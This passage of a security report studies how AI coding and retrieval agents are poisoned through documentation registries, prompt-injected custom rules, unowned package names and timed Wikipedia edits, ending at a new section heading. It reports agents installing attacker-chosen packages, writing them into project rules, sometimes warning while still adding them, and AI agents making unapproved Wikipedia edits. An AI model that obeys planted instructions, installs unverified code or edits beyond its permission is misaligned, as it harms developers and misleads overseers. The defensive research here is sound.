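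Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. A refused login took 0.299 seconds before the altered release and 0.807 seconds after it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He traced the delay to XZ Utils and at first suspected Debian's package, but found that the project's own releases contained a backdoor. He warned Debian privately on March 28, 33 days after the first altered release, and published his findings the next day.

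Debian immediately went back to an older version. The altered releases had reached mostly pre-release systems, including the Fedora 40 beta, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Collin had to review almost three years of changes and confirmed eight as malicious. He published clean releases on May 29. The Debian developer Kekalainen (2025) writes in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years without the slow logins.

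### What rebuilding from source would have exposed

The source code of XZ Utils is in a public repository, which records each change and its author. Many distributions instead built the program from a release archive, a compressed copy of the source that a maintainer prepares and uploads. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, explains that this practice is older than Git, which now manages most repositories. Maintainers also add generated files to an archive to make the program easier to build, so an archive can legitimately differ from the repository.

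Jia Tan used this gap by putting most of the backdoor in the repository's test files and the part that activated it only in the archives. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirms that the test files are harmless without that part. He also states that Jia Tan signed both archives. A packager who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from a maintainer.

One participant on the Debian mailing list (2024) described two ways packagers could have caught or disabled the part that activated the backdoor. They could have compared the archive with the repository and noticed the difference, or deleted the generated files and recreated them from the repository, which would have left the backdoor inactive even if nobody noticed anything. Another participant on the list (2024) had assumed that packagers' tools already made the comparison.

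Regenerating the files is probably the better check, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. Kekalainen found that the archive of a later, clean release differs from the repository in more than 60 files, one of them over 26,000 lines long. Almost the only visible clue in the altered file was a version number of 30, where other packages had 3 or 5. He concludes that a careful packager could not reasonably have noticed the alteration.

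Malka proposes building the program from both the archive and the repository and comparing the finished files. This requires a repeatable build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same file. XZ Utils built repeatably in all 17 past versions of the NixOS package collection that he tested. But when he tried the method on the malicious release, the two files were identical, because the backdoor targeted other distributions and was not added to the NixOS build. The files differed, at 258 and 210 kilobytes, only after he made the build resemble one for a targeted system. The method therefore misses any change that does not affect the build on the tester's system.

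Lins and colleagues point out that a repeatable build doesn't help if it starts from the altered archive, because everyone who repeats it gets the same backdoor. They examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository. A project can also make the archive itself repeatable, so that anyone can recreate it from the repository. PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, has done so. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* argues that human auditors should spend their time on the source code instead of on differences between archives and repositories.

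None of these checks would have exposed what Jia Tan put in the repository openly. Kekalainen thinks that only another XZ developer could have found the test files suspicious, because no test used them. The repository also contained a deliberate typo that disabled one of the program's security features. Cox notes that the change record lists Collin as the committer, so Collin may have read the change and missed the typo. Lins and colleagues suggest requiring a second person to approve each change, but that rule might have failed here too.

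In the Debian mailing list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat objected that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the code that activated the backdoor there too. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed. Bernat is probably right that a trusted maintainer could still have added the code, but more people would have been looking at the repository.

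### Stolen accounts

An attacker can avoid years of work by stealing the account of someone users already trust. On March 31, 2026, attackers used this method against Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they belonged to a North Korean group known as UNC1069.

*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company approached him and invited him to a convincing copy of its Slack workspace. During a video call with what seemed to be a group of staff, he installed a component that appeared to be missing, which gave the attackers control of his computer.

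The attackers published the first altered version at 00:21 UTC. Outsiders noticed at about 01:00 and posted warnings, which the attackers deleted from the project's page. According to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), a second maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account and could not lock the attackers out. That maintainer contacted npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages, and npm removed the altered versions at 03:15.

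| | XZ Utils, 2024 | Axios, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got access | Became a maintainer | Stole a maintainer's account |
| Time taken | 14 months until Jia Tan could change the code directly | About 2 weeks |
| First altered release to detection | 33 days | About 40 minutes |
| Packages that depend on it | Nearly 30,000 in Debian and Ubuntu | 174,000 on npm |
| Evidence of origin | Valid signature by a maintainer | Usual provenance record missing |

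Axios also has over 100 million downloads a week. Two cases are too few to establish how much faster stolen accounts are generally discovered. But the altered Axios versions ran malicious code as soon as anyone installed them, so security companies could detect it immediately. Most package managers now let users delay installing new versions. Waiting a few days would have protected users from the Axios attack but not from the XZ Utils attack.

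Users could also have checked the provenance. The previous Axios release came from an automated publishing system linked to GitHub, while the attackers published theirs directly from Saayman's account after changing its email address. Attackers have since found ways past this check. Valid provenance identifies the system that published a file, but an attacker may control that system. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports another case from September.

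A few stolen accounts can affect many packages. In August 2026, ChainDrop, a program that spreads itself from package to package, began spreading from compromised GitHub accounts tied to the Keyv and Cacheable libraries. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) and TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* appeared on the same day but give different counts.

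### How far the comparison with knowledge bases holds

Many knowledge bases also depend on a few overworked people. NIST's analysts cannot keep up with new records, and a volunteer project in that position would find it hard to refuse steady, competent help. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make such help easier to fake. Knowledge bases may be even more exposed than XZ Utils. Jia Tan used documentation and translations to gain trust there, but needed code for the attack. Agents act on text, so a small edit to the documentation can be enough to attack them.

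Google relied on Collin's judgment of Jia Tan, and the distributions relied on a maintainer's signature. Similarly, an agent's operator and the staff of the database the agent reads may each assume that someone earlier in the chain did the checking.

Some governed corpora are run by government bodies, which know who their analysts are. XZ Utils lacked that protection, and as far as anyone has reported, Collin had only a name and an email address for Jia Tan. Debian's package maintainers meet in person and check one another's identity documents before they accept a new signing key. Such checks make it harder to infiltrate a project under a false name, but they do not stop someone who steals a real analyst's account or bribes the analyst.

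A false record in a knowledge base is harder to detect than the XZ backdoor was. The backdoor had to run, and when it did, it slowed logins and caused memory errors, which Freund could investigate without knowing what was wrong. A false sentence does not run, so it cannot fail a test or slow a login. If someone changes which release a CVE record lists as fixed, the agent answers as quickly and fluently as before, and only a person or program that looks up the correct release will notice. Some false instructions cause visible failures, such as documentation for a function that does not exist, but a careful attacker would avoid those. A false record could therefore easily last longer than 33 days.

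A false text also needs no separate part to activate it. A dishonest curator can put it through the normal process, so the published version matches the approved one. Repeatable builds of an index, which the Archive Framework provides for laws, can expose changes made during copying or indexing, but neither they nor a content hash can expose a falsehood that the curator approved.

Knowledge bases do have one advantage in that an agent can sometimes check a text against an independent original. Packagers could not do this with XZ because the repository was the original. An agent can compare a database of regulations with the published law, or software documentation with the code it describes, provided that the curator does not also control the original. It need only check the few facts that its next action depends on, which is much less work than searching a whole repository for hidden code.

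## Context Hub: false documentation that reviewers could approve

Context Hub is a public registry of programming documentation for AI coding agents. Andrew Ng, the founder of the training company DeepLearning.AI, launched it in March 2026. Anyone can propose a document, a maintainer accepts or rejects it, and agents fetch the accepted text while they write code. An attacker might need only one approval to get a false document into the registry, whereas Jia Tan took more than a year to gain direct write access to XZ Utils.

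### How a document reaches a coding agent

Programs use one another's services through APIs (application programming interfaces), which often change after a model's training ends. Ng (2026) reports in *Context for Coding Agents* that when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write code that calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it used an older interface, although OpenAI had recommended a newer one for about a year. Ng had been writing notes on such changes for his own agents. He and Rohit Prsad built Context Hub over a weekend so that other developers would not each have to write their own.

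An agent searches the registry, fetches the guide for the service it needs and reads it before writing code. It can also save a note about a gap in the guide, and the note will appear the next time it fetches that guide. These notes stay on the user's machine for now, but Ng wants agents to share what they learn. In *Let's Help Agents Share Their Work* (2026), he suggests that agents might someday update the documentation themselves. In the same letter, he reports that the collection grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in a week.

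In late March, Mickey Shmueli, who develops a competing tool called LAP, examined how documentation gets from contributors to agents and published the findings as LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*.

| Step | Who controls the text | What Shmueli found |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Anyone with a GitHub account | No check of the contributor's identity |
| Review | The maintainers | No scan for commands or package names |
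| Publication | The maintainers' delivery network | No integrity check |
| Delivery | Context Hub's software on the developer's machine | The agent receives the text unfiltered |

A maintainer has to accept each document, so Shmueli goes too far in concluding that no validation occurs at any stage. According to SC Media's *New Context Hub service potentially exploitable in AI supply chain attacks*, he also said that he could not be certain what checks happen internally. GitHub keeps a public record of who proposed and accepted each change, and users can read exactly what their agents read. This makes a false document easy to trace once someone notices it, but Context Hub does little to keep false documents out.

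The label "official" is also unreliable, because contributors themselves write the header that states each document's source. An agent that prefers official documents would be relying on the contributor's own claim.

### 240 runs with an invented package

Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, which takes payments. Each included an instruction to install an invented package alongside the real ones. Neither package existed on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and Shmueli did not create them. An attacker would register the name and upload malicious code under it, which could run as soon as a developer installed the package.

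The guides also told the agent to record the package as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads in every session.

Shmueli ran Claude Code with three models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from the smallest to the most capable. He tested each model ten times on each of the two guides at each of four effort levels, which control how much a model reasons, for 240 runs in total. Each run started with a clean project in an isolated container. A script then searched the project's files for the invented name. Each figure below is out of 40 runs.

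| Result | Guide | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package added to the code | Plaid | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| | Stripe | 40 | 14 | 0 |
| Package added to CLAUDE.md | Plaid | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| | Stripe | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Warning to the developer | Plaid | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| | Stripe | 0 | 19 | 9 |

Haiku added the package to the code in all 80 runs and never warned the developer. Sonnet added it in 35 of 80 runs, and less often when it reasoned more (24 of 40 runs at the two lower effort levels, 11 of 40 at the two higher ones). Opus never added it to the code in 80 runs. If the runs were independent, Opus's true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/80)), so a company that runs thousands of sessions could not rule out Opus adding the package in some of them.

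Opus wrote the package into CLAUDE.md as a project dependency in 15 of 40 Stripe runs, without installing it. It may have treated a line of guidance as less risky than an installation. More reasoning did not prevent this. Opus changed the file in one of ten runs at the lowest effort level and in four of ten at the highest. It never warned at the lowest level and warned in four runs at the highest.

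These edits matter because they turn a stranger's text into the project's own rules. A later agent has more reason to obey CLAUDE.md than a page it has just fetched, and developers usually share the file with their colleagues. If Context Hub withdrew the false guide, the rule would remain in every project that had copied it. The test showed that agents changed the file, but not whether a later agent would follow the new rule, because the project was reset after each run. Shmueli nevertheless describes this spread as proven.

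### Why a model could warn of a package and still add it

Shmueli reports that in some runs Sonnet warned the developer about the package and also added it to the list of packages to install. The totals suggest this was uncommon. On the Plaid guide, Sonnet's warnings and additions sum to ten at every effort level, as they would if each run did only one of the two.

The evidence that Sonnet sometimes gave a warning and changed the file in the same run is clearer for CLAUDE.md. At the lowest effort level on the Stripe guide, Sonnet gave a warning in three of the ten runs and changed CLAUDE.md in eight, so it did both in at least one run. The totals for the whole test imply at least four such runs.

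An agent edits files by calling tools and reports to the developer in a separate message, often after the edits, so raising a doubt in that message doesn't automatically undo an edit. The instructions may also have contributed, because they required the agent to follow the setup steps. It may have added the package and mentioned a concern in order to obey while leaving the decision to the developer.

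That works if the developer reads the message before installing anything. In an automated system, perhaps nobody reads it, and the next program installs everything on the list. An operator would do better to have separate software block the installation until someone has checked the package.

### How far the results go

Shmueli had a commercial reason to find fault with Context Hub. LAP generates its documentation from vendors' official specifications and accepts no community text, so the test makes LAP's design look better. Shmueli discloses this and says the files and transcripts from each run are available, so others can check the counts. The conflict of interest more likely affected the choice of target and the alarming tone than the numbers.

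The prompts are a bigger problem. They included instructions to always consult Context Hub and to "Follow the setup steps in the documentation." Ng also advises users to tell their agents to consult the registry, so the first instruction is realistic. The second probably raised the success rate, but Shmueli ran no comparison without it.

The two sets of runs also used different requests, and only the Stripe request repeated the instruction to follow the documentation. Shmueli suggests that Opus was less suspicious on Stripe because an extra package seems more plausible for such a widely used service, but acknowledges that the two guides differed in structure. The repeated instruction could explain the lower suspicion just as well.

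Most importantly, no reviewer saw either guide. Shmueli served the guides from a local disk, which was the responsible choice, since real developers' agents could have fetched them from the public registry. As in most poisoning experiments, the 100% figure for Haiku therefore doesn't measure how often an attacker would get a guide approved.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer models, which might be more careful.

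### Review queues as a security gate

A review queue keeps out false documents only if the reviewers look for them and have enough time. A reviewer of a payment guide will probably check whether it is clear, current and correctly formatted. A guide with one invented package can pass all three checks, because real services often publish helper packages with similar names. The reviewer would have to look up every package to catch the invented one.

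Context Hub's reviewers had little time for that. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 900 documents added in that first week would have taken 150 hours, or almost four weeks for one full-time reviewer. Ng's team was also building an AI research agent to help it write more documents, which would give reviewers even more to check.

Shmueli found that proposals for new documentation were often accepted within hours, and that some core team members approved their own almost immediately. Three proposed security fixes, including one to add integrity checks, had received no reviews. The maintainers had assigned a detailed vulnerability report, filed on March 12, to a team member but never answered it publicly. SC Media quotes Shmueli as saying that the process "appears to prioritize documentation volume over security review".

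Quick approval does not prove that the reviewers read carelessly, and the service was only about two weeks old. ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub*, a catalogue entry from March 20, lists 95 open issues and more than 10,000 GitHub stars, which is a lot of attention for a small team. Shmueli also complains that the project had no security policy file, but the same entry, from the first day of the audit, lists one.

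No one has measured how often the maintainers would catch a false guide. The maintainers could test this by having a colleague secretly submit false guides and remove any that pass review before they are published. They do not appear to have answered Shmueli's findings publicly or announced a fix. Ng had earlier written that they would be careful to provide "strong safeguards for privacy and security" as agents began to learn from one another.

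Shmueli recommends that Context Hub scan each document for commands and unverified package names. This would have caught both invented packages, but an attacker could register the name before submitting the guide, so the scan would also have to check who owns the package and whether the vendor links to it. Shmueli also proposes that contributors prove control of a vendor's web domain before they can call a document official. This would stop impostors, but many useful guides come from people outside the vendor, and those would still need review.

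An AI reviewer could do some of the reviewing. Willison (2026) quotes members of the Claude Code team as saying that Claude has reviewed and fixed most of their changes at least once before they ask a person to look. But a registry receives text from strangers rather than colleagues, and those strangers may write it to fool the reviewer. Even Opus warned in only 39 of Shmueli's 80 runs. It would probably do better if asked to look for false packages, but simply looking up each package name takes less computation and is harder to manipulate.

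### ContextCrush: instructions passed on as written

Context7, a similar documentation service from Upstash, let a software library's maintainers attach "custom rules" that advised AI agents on using the library. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 sent these rules to agents exactly as submitted. The agents received the rules from a server they already trusted and could act on them with whatever permissions they had on the developer's machine.

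The security company Noma disclosed the flaw, which it called ContextCrush, in February 2026. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* describes how an agent that makes an ordinary request for a library's documentation could then send the developer's stored credentials to an attacker and delete files. Upstash published a fix on February 23.

Context7 already had some protection. Backslash Security noted in an earlier warning that Upstash gave each source a trust score based on its code repository and owner, and planned to require anyone who added a source to sign up. Backslash thought the danger came from the structure of connecting agents to other people's text, not from a vulnerability in Context7. ContextCrush shows that Context7 also had a flaw of its own, because it delivered one kind of text without filtering it. A repository owner's good score doesn't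 establish that a particular rule is safe.

ContextCrush was probably easier to fix than Context Hub's weakness, because a service can filter or remove custom rules without losing the documentation. Installation commands are a normal part of a programming guide, so defenders can't treat them as suspicious the way they could in an encyclopedia article. A filter that deleted them all would make the guide useless, so it has to identify which packages are genuine.

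Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) reported on August 19 that the NVD had published a record of the flaw, almost six months after the fix. An agent that relied on CVE records to decide whether its documentation server was safe would have missed the problem until then. VulnCheck rates the flaw's severity at 6.4 (medium), while Security Arsenal rates it at 9 (critical).

### Official documentation that names packages nobody owns

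Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester* reproduces part of an InfoWorld article that presents Shmueli's test as a warning against "non-authoritative" sources. An August 2026 study found a related weakness in documentation that companies publish on their own websites.

The study looked at llms.txt files, which Common Crawl describes as small, curated maps of a website for language models, with a summary and links to the pages that matter. Many companies also use these files to tell agents how to install their software. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Alon Hertz and other researchers at the Israeli startup Pandex found 8,265 files when they scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 sites, or about 1.9%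 of the domains, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered.

The researchers registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more machines at other large companies and startups did so later. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

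Accounts of the study differ in some details. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and a first contact at four minutes. It adds that someone had already used the method with real malware in one case. Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that at least one site was sending visitors to live malware.

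The installations show that agents ran code under names no vendor controlled, which is stronger evidence than Shmueli's simulation. They do not show how each agent found the name. The published accounts mention a record of the programs involved but not of the page the agent had read, and a company may repeat the same mistake in its ordinary documentation. Common Crawl cites a two-month study of one website in which the main AI companies' crawlers never visited. Those crawlers collect pages in bulk, though, whereas a coding agent looks up documentation during a task.

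Companies left these names unclaimed through ordinary neglect. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, lists the likely causes: a project changed its name, a registration lapsed, somebody mistyped a command, or an AI system that helped draft the page invented a package. Such mistakes used to do little harm, because a developer who got an error would look for the right name. Now an attacker can register the name, and an agent that runs the command will install the attacker's code.

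Hertz distinguishes this from prompt injection. According to a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier, the instruction can be harmless when a real company writes it and become dangerous later, when somebody else claims the name. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the company's website. A signature on the file would still be valid, and its content hash would still match, because the attacker changes what the text points to without changing the text.

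An intruder who edited one of these files might also go unnoticed. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) found llms.txt files at 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, and none of the 110 had a control that would detect a change.

The publisher is in the best position to prevent the problem. It can list every package and domain in its files and have software check regularly that it still owns its own names and that the others belong to the owners it expects. An agent's operator cannot make the publisher do this, so the agent needs its own checks.

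Heaton recommends that operators require approval before an agent installs anything, and calls this the only control that blocks this route of attack. But he notes that people who supervise agents rarely think to check who owns an unfamiliar package. An approval prompt is another form of review, and its only reviewer may be busy with something else. It would work better if software first looked up the package and displayed its owner, age and number of downloads. The lookup would have found no package in Shmueli's test, and only a days-old package with almost no users in the Pandex study.

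An agent can also compare dates. If a vendor's page named a package months before anyone published it, the vendor may have meant something else, and the agent should check whether the vendor's own code repository links to the package. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses, also helps, because software can refuse any package not listed until a person adds it. None of these checks is conclusive, since a patient attacker can give a package a long history and a genuine new package has none. An agent that finds a new or unfamiliar package should therefore ask before installing it.

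## Wikipedia: edits that survive in copies after they are reverted

Context Hub's maintainers review a document before agents can fetch it, but a Wikipedia edit usually appears as soon as someone saves it, and volunteers check it afterwards. This works well for readers of the website because editors undo most vandalism quickly. But a copy of Wikipedia keeps each article as it was at the time of copying, so an agent that reads the copy may see a false edit that editors have since undone.

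### How editors correct a live encyclopedia

Wikipedia keeps earlier versions of its articles, so anyone who notices a false edit can restore the previous text, which editors call a revert. Trusted volunteers called patrollers review new pages. PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation's Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War* describes software that helps editors find bad changes. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has trained a model to estimate how likely editors are to revert an edit. Administrators can restrict who may edit an article that attracts vandals, such as one on a politician in the news.

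A few checks come before publication. In 2024 the foundation tested one that prompts people to add a reference to new content. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* found that people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times more likely to publish new content that included a reference and was not reverted within 48 hours. The revert rate for new content fell by 8.6%. The prompt probably helps careless editors more than it stops dishonest ones, who can cite a source that doesn't support the claim.

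### The 6.5% estimate

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia, called dumps. In 2022 it started a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copied the articles in order of their ID numbers, which took nearly a day. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could make a false edit to an article just before the software copied it. The dump would then keep the edit even if editors reverted it minutes later.

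The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. They compared past dumps with the public record of edits to estimate when the software had copied each article. The timing changed so little from one dump to the next that they could usually predict it to within about 30 minutes. They then took all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the comments for phrases that mark a revert. Editors made half of the reverts within about five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour and about 10% took more than a day.

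They combined these results to estimate the share of articles exposed:

exposed share = (1/N) · Σ (1 − pᵢ) · bᵢ

N is the number of articles, and pᵢ is the probability that editors revert a false edit to article i before the software copies it. bᵢ is 1 if the attacker makes the edit before the software copies the article, and 0 otherwise. Editing early gives editors more time to notice, but waiting risks missing the copy. With the best timing, the share of articles copied with a false edit came to 6.5%.

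This estimate is conservative in some ways. The researchers knew each copying time only as a range, so they counted an edit only if it was made before the range began and survived until it ended. They also assumed the attacker would make only one attempt per article. Their data include every kind of reverted edit, and carefully written falsehoods probably last longer.

In other ways the figure probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. It ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its ability to block editors, and the researchers chose the best timing with hindsight. They acknowledge that these limits would probably keep an attacker from reaching 6.5%. The figure is more useful as the average chance that one well-timed edit would have entered a dump.

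Of the 35 other language editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because software copies a small encyclopedia faster and on a more predictable schedule. The median poisoning rate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

They proposed two countermeasures. The first is for the foundation to copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place all day. Assuming that editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, they calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24). That average looks low, since by their figures a tenth of reverts take more than a day. The second is to hold each dump for a day and apply any reverts by trusted editors before releasing it. By their estimate, this would leave 10% of the vandalism in place, compared with 50% if the dump were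 held for five minutes. Both measures work less well for articles with little activity and for small language editions, where reverts take longer.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and Wikimedia's own researchers acknowledged it. In January 2026 the foundation dropped the mid-month dump and introduced a new export, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. It apparently made these changes for other reasons, since the engineers described the new files as more stable and did not mention poisoning.

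An attacker now has about 12 chances a year to get an edit into an English dump, down from 24. But an edit that gets in can stay in the newest dump for up to 31 days, compared with at most 19 under the old schedule. The new export draws on an internal data table, so the old way of predicting copying times may not work on it. But the engineers said they had no plan to remove the older job that produces the main file of current articles, which many people's software still uses.

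The foundation also sells faster access through Wikimedia Enterprise, which offers full copies monthly for free and daily for paying customers, as well as hourly files of changes and a live stream. Its January announcement, *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026), instead describes the full copies as "updated every hour". Operators should check the date on the file they download.

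Since May 2024 the service has sent the model's estimate of revert risk with each edit. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* explains that customers can use this estimate to decide whether to take an edit or wait for the next one. The data also shows whether Wikipedia is keeping a new article out of search engines. Wikipedia does this for 90 days unless a patroller approves the article sooner, so search engines can index a false article after 90 days even if nobody has reviewed it.

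### Three hours on Wikipedia, a week in the index

Carlini and colleagues studied training data, where an attacker has to alter a certain share of a huge collection. Attacking retrieval requires much less, because one false article may be enough if it answers the question the attacker is targeting. The attacker can also try again when the next copy is made.

Suppose a company rebuilds its AI agent's index from a fresh copy of Wikipedia every Monday at 2 p.m. One Monday at noon, someone raises the maximum safe dose in an article about a medicine, and an editor reverts the change at 3 p.m. The 2 p.m. rebuild has already copied the false dose, so the agent can serve it until the next rebuild a week later, although it was on Wikipedia for only three hours.

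A vandal who doesn't know the schedule would need luck. The chance that a weekly copy falls within a given three-hour period is 3/168, or 1.8%. The same calculation for other schedules gives:

| Time between copies | Chance of catching a randomly timed 3-hour edit | Time the agent can serve it if caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4% | 720 hours |
| 7 days | 1.8% | 168 hours |
| 1 day | 12.5% | 24 hours |
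| 1 hour | 100% | 3 hours |

In every row, the chance multiplied by the time is three hours, so copying more often does not reduce the average exposure to random vandalism. It replaces rare, long exposures with frequent, short ones. Copying more often does help against an attacker who knows the schedule and can time an edit to be copied. Such an attacker gains 168 hours from a weekly copy but only three from an hourly one. An operator who can't copy more often could at least copy at unpredictable times.

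The table assumes each refresh works. tianpan.co's *The Wiki Edit Mid-Flight When Your RAG Pipeline Read It* (2026) argues for updating the index whenever a page changes instead of on a schedule, but says such a system is harder to run. If updates back up, the index may be six hours out of date before the operator notices. An alarm based on the age of the latest update would catch this sooner.

### Waiting periods and withdrawals

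A live stream delivers vandalism as quickly as corrections. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Realtime API* includes among its common questions what to do about vandalised text that has already reached a customer's site. An operator can keep out much of this text by holding each edit for a day and admitting it only if it is still in the article. With that delay, the false dose, which was removed after three hours, would never enter the index.

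Now suppose that the false dose stays on Wikipedia for 30 hours. It enters the index at hour 24. If the editor's revert at hour 30 must also wait a day, it takes effect at hour 54, so the agent serves the false dose for 30 hours, as long as Wikipedia did. If the operator admits reverts at once, the agent serves it for only six hours. But an attacker could then use a revert to remove a true statement, so Carlini and colleagues would accept these late changes only from trusted editors. An operator could apply this rule because Wikimedia Enterprise supplies the editor's experience and special rights with each version.

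A waiting period also delays urgent corrections. If a regulator withdraws the medicine and an editor updates the article within minutes, the agent may keep recommending it for another day. The operator can't safely exempt every edit that looks urgent, because an attacker can pass off a false edit as a recent update, as in *DenialRAG*. The agent would do better to tell the user that a newer, unconfirmed version exists and to check the regulator's own notice.

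The operator can shorten most delays by holding only edits with a high revert risk. This will still delay some ordinary edits. In one sample record, the model gave a 72% chance of reversion to an edit that its author described as an attempt to simplify a table cell. The model predicts whether editors will undo a change, not whether the change is false, so an established editor's false change to one number might get a low score.

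Notices of withdrawn edits help when a false edit has already entered the index. If the company with the weekly copy also receives changes and applies them within an hour, the false dose lasts at most four hours after the edit, not 168. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the differences between the Realtime streaming event types* lists three kinds of notice, for updates, deletions and changes in visibility. Editors use visibility changes to hide harmful or private text. A revert changes the article's content, so it arrives as an ordinary update, and an operator who processes only deletions would keep the false dose. Notices of deletion or hiding may contain no article text, so the operator's software has to remove the old passages and vectors without waiting for replacements. It should also clear any saved answers based on them.

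Each version of a Wikipedia article has its own number, so before giving a dose the agent can fetch the current version and compare it with the stored one. If the doses differ, it can read the page history and look for a medical source. Checking the live page alone is not enough, because it may contain the false edit while the older copy is still correct. A content hash doesn't show which dose is correct, because it only identifies the version the operator holds.

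### Products that use Wikipedia, and attempts to edit it

Some of the largest AI companies take content from these services. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google. The announcement does not give each company's refresh interval or list the products that use retrieval. Wikimedia Enterprise's *How SimPPL fact checks social media* gives more detail about a smaller project, a search system for fact-checkers that combines full copies with lookups of single articles.

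AI systems also retrieve from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues warned in *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2016) that vandalism there puts every system that uses the data at risk. Wikimedia Deutschland has since built a vector database of Wikidata for AI developers. At its launch in October 2025, it held 30 million entries but no entirely new information from the previous year, according to *Wikidata ai friendly database*, a copy of a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Saadé, who spoke for the project, said that small edits would matter little because each vector captures only a general idea of an item.

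That is reasonable for finding the right item, but a changed date or dose is also a small edit. Wikidata's *Vector Database* suggests that developers search the stored vectors and then fetch the latest data from Wikidata. An outdated index then does little harm, although the agent can still pick up a false edit that is live when it fetches the data.

Evidence of attempts to change Wikipedia is easier to find than evidence of their effects on AI answers. On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers and that almost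 all were tests. The agents were apparently trying to use Wikimedia's tools, not to plant false facts, but the foundation warned that agents could make misleading edits at scale.

Organised editing of contested topics is closer to poisoning. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, says in *Damage Done* (2026) that biased edits remain on Wikipedia because nobody has reviewed the work of editors the site has banned. ADL has a strong position in these disputes, and people disagree about which edits are biased. Still, blocking an account does not undo its earlier edits, and a waiting period of a day or a week would not stop text that has stood for years.

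None of these reports measured whether an AI product repeated a planted edit, and Korn's test with a Wikipedia corpus bypassed the editors. Researchers could measure the effect without vandalising anything by finding false edits that were saved in past dumps before editors reverted them, then asking AI products about the facts involved.

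## Security agents given false vulnerability write-ups

Researchers and hobbyists post thousands of write-ups about software flaws, and nobody removes false ones the way Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism. A write-up explains how a flaw works and how someone exploited it, in more detail than a CVE record. It often appears on a blog or on GitHub before NIST has analysed the official record, if NIST analyses it at all. Security agents retrieve write-ups when they test a company's own systems for weaknesses or decide what to fix.

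Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested whether one false write-up could change what such an agent does.

### One false write-up among thousands

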